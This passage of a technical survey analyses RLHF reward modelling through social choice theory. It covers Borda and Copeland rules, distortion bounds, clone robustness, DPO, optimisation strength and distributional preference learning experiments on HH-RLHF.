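$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to 1 for small $\eta$ and close to $\eta/2$ for large $\eta$. The distortion of the Borda rule is at most $D(\eta)^2$, so it grows no faster than $\eta^2$. It is always greater than $D(\eta)$, and for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$. At $\eta=4.6$, their formulas put it between 3.1 and 5.5.

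The upper bound comes from enclosing the logistic curve between straight lines. Let $U(x)$ be the average utility of answer $x$ and let $\ell=(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$, the slope of the line from the middle of the curve to its value at $\eta$. At the middle itself, the slope is $\tfrac14$. For any two answers,

$$\eta\big(\ell\,U(x)-\tfrac14U(y)\big)\;\le\;p(x,y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\eta\big(\tfrac14U(x)-\ell\,U(y)\big).$$

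Let $w$ be the Borda winner, $x^*$ the answer with the highest average utility and $\bar U$ the average utility of the comparison set. Averaging over opponents and using $B(w)\ge B(x^*)$ gives

$$\tfrac14U(w)+\big(\tfrac14-\ell\big)\bar U\;\ge\;\ell\,U(x^*).$$

Since the winner's Borda count is at least one half and $\tfrac14/\ell=D(\eta)$, we have $\bar U\le D(\eta)\,U(w)$. Substituting this into the inequality gives $U(x^*)\le D(\eta)^2\,U(w)$. The factor $D(\eta)$ is squared because the proof uses the straight-line estimate twice, to compare the winner with the best answer and with the average opponent.

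Some of this loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues show that if each rater contributes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below $D(\eta)$ when there are many answers. Their construction resembles the college-aid example. Suppose $\eta=4.6$ and about 10.5% of raters assign a utility of 1 to one special answer and 0 to the rest, while everyone else assigns 0 to the special answer and 0.05 to the rest. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, so no rule can identify the special answer, although its average utility is 2.3 times that of any other. The maximal lotteries rule, which picks answers at random with carefully chosen probabilities, achieves this limit. Nash learning, one of the remedies for disagreement, extends the rule to language models.

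A higher $\eta$ means that raters make fewer mistakes, but it makes the guarantee worse. At $\eta=1$, raters choose the worst possible answer over the best about 27% of the time, yet the Borda rule's distortion is at most 1.17, because the curve relating preference strength to choice probability is almost straight over that range. As $\eta$ grows, choices reveal less about how strongly raters prefer an answer, and in the limit where they always choose the answer they prefer, the Borda rule has no finite distortion. Nobody knows the right $\eta$ for a real population of raters, and a worst case does not show what usually happens.

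The bounds also assume that training moves all probability to the top-scoring answer, whereas real training keeps the language model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$. In their construction, raters compare $a$ and $b$ almost entirely with a third answer $c$, which nearly always wins. Because a tiny minority loves $b$, it loses to $c$ slightly less often than $a$ does, so $b$ gets the higher score even though $a$ has a far higher average utility. The starting model almost never produces $c$, the best of the three, so training shifts probability from $a$ to $b$ instead of to $c$.

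This result depends on a large gap between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the starting model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when the two match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse training with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can be. They conclude, more favourably, that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner".

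### What raters can gain by lying

In the three-answer example, supporters of $a$ can lift it above $b$ by falsely reporting that they prefer $c$ to $b$. This works if more than 10% of all raters do it. If 20% do, the fitted scores are about 0.69 for $a$ and 0.55 for $b$.

Here the lie also raises average utility from 2.8 to 6, but the same tactic can harm everyone who uses it. Suppose 45% of raters rank $a$ over $b$ over $c$, another 45% rank $b$ over $a$ over $c$, and the remaining 10% rank $c$ first. If both large groups falsely rank the other group's favorite last, $c$ beats both $a$ and $b$ by 55 to 45 and receives the highest score, although 90% of raters like it least.

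Borda count can give voters a reason to lie about their preferences, but so can most alternatives. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when three or more options can win, any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance either lets one voter decide or sometimes gives someone a reason to lie.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider strategic behaviour a less pressing concern for reward models than for elections, because there are very many possible answers and the outcome is a set of scores instead of one winner. They cite work on a related problem, binary classification, in which about 10% of labelers had to coordinate to change the result substantially. A paid rater who sees one pair at a time and knows neither the other candidate answers nor the other raters' choices would also find it hard to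 misreport strategically. The risk is greater if a company trains on its users' choices, since an organized group of users has a stake in the outcome and can coordinate.

### Arguments for and against Borda count

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, although three of the five rank blue first. The paper calls this result counterintuitive, but a supporter of Borda count would say that red is the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second while two people rank blue last. The rankings cannot settle this because they don't show how much the three would lose by getting red or how much the two would lose by getting blue.

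Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a consensus choice and note that Borda count gives polarizing answers lower scores. This can be valuable for a chatbot that must give similar answers to everyone. Borda count also limits the influence of extreme preferences. Suppose 5% of raters would gain 100 units from an answer that mocks a religious minority, and the other 95% would each lose 4. The answer would raise the average benefit by 1.2 units, but it would lose under Borda count. Averaging numerical ratings would also give raters a reason to exaggerate, whereas raters who rank the answers can put a favourite no higher than first.

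Eric Maskin defends Borda count on axiomatic grounds in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025). Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because it excludes all information about how strongly people feel. He proposes a weaker condition that also lets the group's ranking depend on how many options each person places between the two. He shows that Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with Arrow's other requirements and a few standard ones.

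This argument depends on how well the step count measures strength of preference. In the three-answer example, the step count favours $b$ although the utilities strongly favour $a$. In an election, voters have at least heard of the candidates ranked between their first and last choices. When a developer trains a reward model, the answers in between are whichever ones the language model happened to generate, so the apparent strength of a preference depends partly on chance.

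The standard criticism of the Borda rule is that it rewards bland answers. Suppose raters compare five short stories, and 70% of them rank a distinctive story first while the rest rank it last. Every rater ranks a competent, forgettable story second. The forgettable story beats three of its four rivals in every ranking, so it wins 75% of its comparisons. The distinctive story wins 70%, the share of raters who rank it first, so it scores lower even though it is the majority winner. With ten stories, more than about 89% of raters would have to rank the distinctive story first for it to score higher.

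*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some language models feel like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training. The mechanism is real, but a model's blandness is weak evidence that Borda count caused it, because guidelines that reward caution or training that concentrates on a few high-scoring answers could have the same effect. A developer with enough votes on each pair can test the explanation by checking how often the top-scoring answer loses a head-to-head vote to a more distinctive one.

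## How choices in the pipeline change the rule

Developers routinely depart from the conditions of the Borda theorem. Some departures replace Borda count with another voting rule, and others keep Borda count but change its winner.

### Majority labels before fitting

Developers who collect several judgments on each pair often keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects do this and treat the minority votes as noise. The fit then uses, in place of $p(a,b)$,

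$$m(a,b)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(a,b)>\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } p(a,b)=\tfrac12\\ 0 & \text{if } p(a,b)<\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

With a small penalty on large scores, the theorem still holds for these labels, so the scores rank answers by the number of head-to-head majority votes they win. This is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951.

In the three-answer example, $a$ wins two majority votes, $b$ wins one and $c$ none, so $a$ replaces $b$ at the top. This is better here because $a$ also has the highest average benefit. But the Copeland rule treats a majority of 51% like one of 99%. Suppose 51% of raters rank $a$ over $b$ over $c$ and 49% rank $b$ over $c$ over $a$. The rule puts $a$ first, although almost half of the raters rank it last and everyone ranks $b$ first or second.

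With majority labels, the gaps between scores also lose their meaning. A 60 to 40 vote looks unanimous, so only the penalty keeps the scores finite. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$ added to the total loss over the three pairs, the gap between $a$ and $b$ is 1.76 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 3.39 for $\lambda=0.01$.

Small panels of raters produce a rule between the two. Suppose that many randomly chosen panels judge each pair and the developer records each panel's majority. A panel of three prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability 0.648, and a panel of five with probability 0.683, compared with 0.6 for a single rater. Adding each answer's probabilities of beating the other two gives the following totals.

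| Raters per panel | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1 |

$b$ still wins with three raters per panel, but $a$ wins with five. A developer who went from three raters to five to get cleaner labels would therefore change the top answer, even if every rater's preferences stayed the same.

### Which answers the raters compare

Borda count depends on the opponents. In the three-answer example, the difference between the Borda counts of $a$ and $b$ is

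$$B(a)-B(b)=0.1\,\big(q(a)+q(b)\big)-0.3\,q(c)=0.1-0.4\,q(c).$$

Answer $a$ therefore leads whenever $c$ makes up less than a quarter of the comparison set. Raters dislike $c$, and $b$'s lead comes from beating $c$ by a wider margin than $a$ does.

Near-copies can change these proportions by accident. Suppose the language model produces two more versions of $b$ that differ only in wording. Raters split evenly among the three versions and judge each against $a$ and $c$ exactly as they judged $b$. Answer $a$ now wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the four other answers, so its win rates total 2.4. This puts it ahead of $b$, which totals $0.4+0.5+0.5+0.9=2.3$. With only one extra version, the two tie at 1.8.

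Halpern and colleagues argue that such near-copies are common because a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas. The number of versions of each idea then reflects how the model generates text, not what raters want.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give a formal test for this problem. Let $M$ be the set of answers that raters compare and $r$ the scores fitted to it. Let $r'$ be the scores after the developer adds one answer $x'$, with both fits using the population's true vote shares. A fitting method is robust to near-copies if, for every $M$ and every tolerance $\delta>0$, there is a distance $\epsilon>0$ such that whenever $x'$ lies within $\epsilon$ of some answer $x$ in $M$,

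$$|r'(x)-r'(x')|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad|r'(y)-r(y)|\le\delta\ \text{ for every } y\in M.$$

The copy must score about the same as the original, and adding it must barely change any other score. The standard fit fails this test because a copy of $b$ counts as a whole extra opponent for $a$ and $c$, however similar it is to $b$. The change in their scores therefore does not shrink as the copy gets closer to $b$.

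As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. An embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, gives each answer a position in a space $S$. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of $S$ that lies closer to $y$ than to any other compared answer. The new loss is

$$-\sum_{x,y\in M}w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x,y)\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{x\in M}w(x)\,r(x)^2.$$

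The fitted scores then rank answers by a weighted win rate, with $w$ in place of $q$. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to near-copies if raters' opinions change gradually with distance.

They illustrate the weights with answers at three corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), which get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third answer is added at (0.9,1), the copy gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. If $b$ and its two copies in the three-answer example shared $b$'s original weight of one third in this way, $b$ would lead $a$ again by 0.60 to 0.57.

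The result depends on the measure of similarity. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ at the three corners of the square, $b$ would lead if $c$ were at a corner with weight 0.375, but $a$ and $b$ would tie if $c$ were at the corner with weight 0.25. Instructions to take a drug with food and to take it without food may have almost the same embedding, although raters judge them very differently. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance and reference space, so the developer still has to decide which answers count as close.

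Procaccia and colleagues tested the standard and weighted losses on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Reward models trained with the standard loss scored romance highest on the original data and art highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the average scores of the three topics stayed about the same. This confirms that the effect can appear in neural networks trained on text, where each answer appears in only one comparison. The study is weak evidence about how often the effect occurs, because it used a single prompt and simulated raters. Procaccia and colleagues also expect ordinary answers to this prompt to be less sharply divided by topic.

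### Scores that share parameters

A real reward model computes all its scores from the same weights. The simplest case is a linear model, which describes each answer $y$ by a list of features $\phi(y)$ and scores it by a weighted sum $r(y)=\theta\cdot\phi(y)$. A developer can build one by freezing a language model's internal representation of text and training only a final layer.

At the minimum of the loss, a linear model satisfies

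$$\sum_{a,b}q(a)\,q(b)\Big[\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)-p(a,b)\Big]\big(\phi(a)-\phi(b)\big)=0.$$

A linear reward model changes the balance equation behind the Borda result. When each answer's score is free, prediction errors must cancel for each answer, but in a linear model they need to cancel only for each feature, and there may be far fewer features than answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives the same kind of condition and notes that it holds only on average over the training data, not for each data source separately.

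As a result, a linear model can reverse a preference that every rater shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves this for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of other losses. To make its construction easier to follow, let the two features stand for an answer's extra length and its number of worked examples. Answer $a$ is at (2,1), $b$ at (1,1) and $c$ at (0,0). Seventy percent of the raters value length and examples equally, so they rank $a$ over $b$ over $c$. The other 30% want short answers and don't care about examples, so they rank $c$ over $b$ over $a$.

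As shown earlier, the best-fitting scores for these rankings and shares are evenly spaced, about 0.58 apart. The three answers have lengths 2, 1 and 0, so length alone produces this spacing. The fit therefore gives length a weight of 0.58 and examples a weight of zero, although 70% of the raters care about examples.

Suppose that the language model writes an answer $d$ at (−1,2), which is one unit shorter than $c$ and has two examples. All raters prefer $d$ to $c$. The raters who want short answers like its length, and for the others the two examples outweigh the lost length. But the reward model scores $d$ at −0.58 and $c$ at 0, so it predicts that only 36% of raters prefer $d$.

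Asking raters to compare the pair does not always correct the order. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* adds a near-copy of each of the three answers and places the copy of $c$ so that every rater prefers it to the original. With the copy of $c$ at (−0.01, 0.02) and the copies of $a$ and $b$ shorter by 0.01, the fitted weights are about 0.56 for length and 0.02 for examples. With these weights, the copy of $c$ scores about 0.005 below $c$, even though the data include every rater's preference for the copy. An error this small would hardly matter in practice, but the unrestricted fit never makes this mistake.

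A linear model trained on majority labels returns the majority ranking whenever some linear model can express that ranking. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* also proves that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority vote violates unanimity in some cases.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to the limit that disagreement puts on the size of the weights. When raters disagree about a pair, the loss grows if the two scores move far apart in either direction. Within this limit, comparisons that are common, or that involve answers with very different features, influence the weights most. In the example, $a$ and $c$ differ by two units of length, while $c$ and its copy differ by a hundredth of a unit, so the unanimous vote has almost no influence.

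Unanimity can also fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree $k$, using $k(k+1)+2$ answers, which is 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and weights of limited size, where the number of answers also grows with the flexibility of the model. Both proofs use carefully arranged cases, so they do not show how often a large reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

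Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous. Unanimity is more common when a developer follows a written set of principles and treats each principle as a voter, the case that interests Hollender and Kraiczy. Their result means that, in this case, an answer could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still score higher.

They also find that a linear model respects unanimity, even on pairs that raters never compared, if the differences between compared answers point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same magnitude. In the case above, a developer would need comparisons in which the use of examples varies independently of answer length. Real datasets do not meet these conditions, and even when they hold, the model can still go against majority preferences. Still, the result suggests that choosing comparisons carefully could help more than changing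 the loss.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on raters' choices without fitting a reward model first. It relies on the ideal solution to the training objective,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(y)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

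Every language model therefore implies a set of scores. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly to lower that loss.

Training directly on preferences, without a reward model, still applies a voting rule. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with unlimited data, ranking answers by $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$, the factor by which training changes an answer's probability, gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. An answer with a high Borda count can therefore remain rare if the starting model almost never produced it.

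Shirali and colleagues argue that training should maximize the average reward over types of user. DPO does not do this because anonymous choices do not reveal the average.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average. If answers 1 and 2 are equally common in the data and answer 3 makes up 2% of it, DPO also favours answer 2. If the share of answer 3 rises to 4%, DPO favours answer 1. Answers 1 and 2 almost tie head to head, but answer 1 beats answer 3 in 57% of comparisons and answer 2 does so in only 52%, so a few more comparisons with answer 3 change which answer DPO favours. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

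The researchers found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party favoured each response. When all responses were equally common as opponents, Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moderately changing how often each response served as an opponent changed the Borda winner. The researchers selected this question and estimated the rewards from a choice model, so the survey shows that real opinions can produce the effect, but not that they usually do.

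### Optimisation strength

A larger $\beta$ turns the same gap between scores into a larger difference in probability, whether the scores come from a reward model or from DPO. In the three-answer example, the fitted scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1.03, 1.17 and 0. If the starting model produces each answer a third of the time, ideal training gives the following probabilities.

| $\beta$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
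|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| 10 | 19% | 81% | under 0.1% |
| 30 | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% |

At $\beta=1$ the model still produces $a$ often. At $\beta=30$ it almost always gives the answer that 60% of raters would reject in favor of $a$. The scores rank the answers the same way in all three rows, but the model goes from choosing randomly among the answers to almost always giving the same one.

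The effect is easiest to see with only two answers. If the starting model produces both equally often and a share $p$ of raters prefers one of them, ideal training makes the model produce it with probability

$$\frac{p^\beta}{p^\beta+(1-p)^\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1$ the model's answers match the vote. At $\beta=10$ a 55 to 45 vote becomes 88 to 12, and a 70 to 30 vote gives the minority's answer a probability of about 0.02%. Halpern and colleagues call this loss of variety "preference collapse". If the reward model is overconfident on contested pairs, the gaps are already too wide before this step.

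The starting model can delay the effect. Suppose it produces $a$ 60% of the time, $b$ 10% and $c$ 30%. At $\beta=10$ the trained model still gives $a$ more often than $b$, by 58% to 42%. At $\beta=30$ it gives $b$ 93% of the time. A test at a low $\beta$ could therefore miss a distortion that appears at a higher one. Real training also stops before it reaches the ideal solution, so $\beta$ alone does not determine how far the model has moved.

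### Records that identify the rule

No one can tell from the finished reward model alone which of these choices produced its scores, so the developer has to record the choices from the start.

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Each rater's vote on each pair, with an anonymous rater number and the method for merging votes | Whether the scores follow Borda count, the Copeland rule or something in between |
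| All the answers that raters compared, the model and settings that generated them, and any filtering | Which opponents each answer faced, and how many were near-copies |
| The embedding, distance and weights used against near-copies | Which answers the developer treated as the same |
| The loss, the penalty, the structure of the reward model and the parts that stayed frozen | How far the scores could depart from the votes |
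| The starting model, the value of $\beta$ and the point at which training stopped | How strongly training amplified the gaps |

The individual votes are the most important record, because a developer can't recover them from majority labels. But they are of limited use if each pair has only one vote, as is common. A developer can fill this gap with a small audit in which, for a sample of prompts, 20 raters judge each of the ten pairs among five answers. This takes 200 judgments per prompt. The developer can then compute the Borda and Copeland rankings and check which one the reward model's scores match more closely. The developer can also use the unanimous pairs to measure how often the model reverses a preference that all raters share.

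Twenty votes give only a rough estimate of each share. If the true share is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The two rankings also agree on many prompts. An audit therefore needs enough prompts on which they differ, and the developer should use the votes to choose those prompts before looking at the model's scores.

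## Detecting criteria that the data do not record

An audit with 20 raters per pair shows where raters disagree, but only on the prompts it covers. Many preference datasets hold a single anonymous vote on each pair. For such data, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. They intend the width of the range to show how much an answer's value depends on information missing from the data, such as who the rater was or which criterion they applied.

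### Two losses and a summary statistic

DPL uses the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model and changes only the model's output and the loss. In the mean-and-variance version, the model gives each answer a mean score $\hat\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(a)$, which together define a normal distribution. To predict a comparison, the method draws one score from each answer's distribution, independently, and asks how often the first is higher. If a rater chose $a$ over $b$, the loss is

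$$-\log\Phi(d/s),\qquad s^2=\hat\sigma(a)^2+\hat\sigma(b)^2,\qquad d=\hat\mu(a)-\hat\mu(b),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers $a$ is 76%. If the standard deviation of $a$ rises to 3, the chance drops to 62%. An ordinary reward model can lower its confidence in a preference only by moving the two scores closer together, which changes its predictions about other answers too.

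The categorical version replaces the normal curve with probabilities on a fixed set of scores $u_1<\dots<u_n$. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The loss is

$$-\log\sum_{i,j}\hat p(u_i\mid a)\,\hat p(u_j\mid b)\,w_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & u_i>u_j\\ \tfrac12 & u_i=u_j\\ 0 & u_i<u_j.\end{cases}$$

This version can put half of an answer's probability near 0 and half near 1, which suits an answer that some raters love and others hate. A normal curve can't do this because it has only one peak. The researchers also added a small bonus for spreading the probability out, to stabilise training.

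The statistic $r^2$ summarises the result for a whole dataset:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb E[\hat\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across answers, and the second term in the denominator is the average variance within each answer's distribution. If four answers have means of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the numerator is 1.25. With standard deviations of 0.5, $r^2$ is 0.83, and with standard deviations of 1.5 it is 0.36. A low $r^2$ suggests that much of the variation in value comes from hidden context. Collecting more comparisons need not shrink the variance within an answer's distribution, because that variance does not reflect a shortage of data.

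Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried DPL on the simulated data they had used to test the Borda result. In those data, hidden context affects only the answers from 0.8 upwards, and DPL correctly gave those answers wide distributions.

The comparisons contain enough information to detect a criterion that the data do not record. The answer 0.9, which is worth either 1.8 or nothing, wins half of its comparisons with 0.1 and half with 0.7, although 0.7 always beats 0.1. No single score for 0.9 can produce that record, but a distribution of scores that extends well above and well below the scores of the other two answers can.

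### Helpfulness and harmlessness labels in one dataset

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both, without telling it which criterion applied. Training on the mixture gave the lowest $r^2$ in both versions of DPL.

| Training labels | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
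|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The drop is clear within each column, but values can't be compared across columns, because 0.53 comes from a mixture of criteria in the first and a single criterion in the second. Without a single-criterion set for comparison, a developer with mixed data would have little basis for calling 0.53 low.

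The researchers then scored 187 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer, and counted how often a model gave the unsafe answer the higher score. They also measured how often the model's scores matched raters' judgments about which of two answers was more helpful.

| Reward model | Unsafe answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
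| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by a low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by a low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low quantile is the score that an answer exceeds 99% of the time according to its distribution. For a normal distribution it is $\hat\mu-2.33\,\hat\sigma$. Suppose an unsafe answer does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A safe answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The unsafe answer has the higher mean, but its low quantile is −1.33, below the safe answer's −0.20.

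Scored by their means, both DPL models favoured the unsafe answer more often than the ordinary model did. Scored by the quantile, they favoured it less often. The ordinary model chose the unsafe answer in 47 pairs, the mean-and-variance model in 38 and the categorical model in 25. The mean-and-variance model's improvement of nine pairs is smaller than the increases of 10 and 13 pairs that came from switching the loss alone, so the categorical model's improvement is more convincing. The researchers tested the reward models' scores and did not train a language model on them, so these figures don't measure how a chatbot would behave.

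A more basic limit is that the researchers had to create the hidden context. In the published data, the two sets of prompts differ so much that a model can infer the rater's criterion from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Its labels by the original criterion matched the human labels 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's raters. So the experiment shows that DPL responds when the labels follow two criteria in roughly equal proportions and nothing in the text reveals which one applies. It is weak evidence that DPL would find a criterion that only a few raters applied.

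Low-quantile scoring also penalizes every divisive answer, including safe ones. In the college-aid example, mentioning the Pell Grant gets a low-quantile score of −1, which reflects the small loss to high-income students. This rule would therefore leave the grant out, even though mentioning it is better on average.

### What a single pair cannot show

When raters split 50 to 50 between two answers, they might all be indifferent, or two equal camps might hold opposite views. If the means are equal, the mean-and-variance formula gives $\Phi(0)=50\%$ whatever the standard deviations are, so the votes on this pair give no information about the width of either distribution. *RewardUQ* (2026) makes the related point that the Bradley–Terry model treats the reward as fixed and attributes all of the randomness to the rater's choice, while a normal model with varying widths attributes it to the reward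 itself.

Any evidence about width therefore has to come from comparisons with other answers. If a good answer has a mean of 1 and a poor one has a mean of −1, both with standard deviations of 0.7, then a middling answer with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation beats the good answer 16% of the time and the poor one 84% of the time. A polarizing answer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 beats them 42% and 58% of the time, although it beats the middling answer exactly half the time.

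This works only if the answer wins about half of its comparisons because raters are polarized. If raters cannot follow an answer and guess whenever they see it, it would also win about half of its comparisons against everything, and DPL would give it a wide distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept this ambiguity. They count careless choice as hidden context and note that the wide region in their simulation could represent either cause. But a developer would want to rewrite a confusing answer and might want to keep a polarizing one.

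The reward model's mistakes can also widen a distribution. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) points out that training on this kind of objective reduces the variance when the model predicts a choice correctly and increases it when the model is wrong. If all raters prefer the sound proof in a pair but the model can't tell which one is sound, it can't reliably predict their choice, and its distributions may widen even though the raters agree.

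### How many comparisons the widths need

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone cannot fully determine the mean-and-variance model. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves the predictions unchanged, as it does with Bradley–Terry scores. In the mean-and-variance model, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged.

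For $n$ answers to one prompt, this leaves $2n-2$ unknowns, but the data contain at most $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise preference probabilities. Two answers give one probability for two unknowns, and three answers give three probabilities for four unknowns. Raters would have to compare at least four answers to a prompt with one another before the widths could be determined even in principle. The categorical version with ten scores has nine unknowns per answer, so it would need at least 19 answers.

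HH-RLHF has only two answers per prompt, so the widths that DPL learns from it must come from the neural network generalising by treating answers to different prompts as similar. This assumption is reasonable, and the experiment suggests that it can work, but the votes on any one prompt cannot confirm it.

The same problem affects $r^2$. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so a model can add a different constant to the means for each prompt. If it raised all its scores by 5 for half of the prompts, it would predict every comparison as before, but the means would vary more and $r^2$ would rise. Calculating $r^2$ within each prompt avoids this, because shifting or rescaling all of a prompt's scores then has no effect, but it requires several answers per prompt.

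DPL also draws the two scores independently, although one rater judges both answers. A rater who values warmth will raise the scores of all warm answers together. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) shows that once scores can be correlated, comparisons determine only the variance of the difference between two scores,

$$s_{ab}=\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2-2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b).$$

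The difference between two answers has variance 2 if they are uncorrelated with variances of 1 each, or if they have variances of 1 and 5 and a covariance of 2. If their means are equal, raters would make exactly the same choices in both cases, but ranking by low quantile ties the answers in the first case and puts the second answer far behind in the second case. The ranking therefore depends on the independence assumption as well as on the votes.

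The shape of the distribution is no easier to recover than its width. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that infinitely many mixtures of raters can produce the same pairwise preference probabilities when the raters' identities are unknown. They train a small set of reward models so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of raters who do. They accept any set that fits, without trying to reconstruct the original groups.

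### Labels that separate the explanations

The strongest result on 50/50 splits is in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026), which considers three explanations: every rater is unsure and picks at random, two groups hold firm and opposite views, or the raters have no preference but had to choose (non-attitudes). The paper proves that anonymous forced choices fit all three equally well, so any test that uses only these votes must be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases it tries to separate.

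Asking the same rater twice removes part of the ambiguity. Record each choice as +1 or −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance, across raters, of each rater's average choice. It is 0 if all raters are equally unsure and 1 if two equal camps never waver. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two different raters disagree about the pair and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater disagrees with his or her own earlier choice.

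When raters split 70 to 30 on a pair, two different raters disagree 42% of the time. If raters also reverse their own choices 42% of the time when asked again, $\tau$ is 0 and the split comes entirely from raters' uncertainty. If they reverse their choices 10% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.64, out of a possible 0.84, and most of the split reflects settled differences between people. With 50 raters judging the pair twice, the 10% would have a standard error of about four percentage points. The formula assumes that a rater's two choices are independent given the rater's stable view. Raters who remember their first choice and repeat it will look more settled than they are, so the pair should be repeated later, among other pairs.

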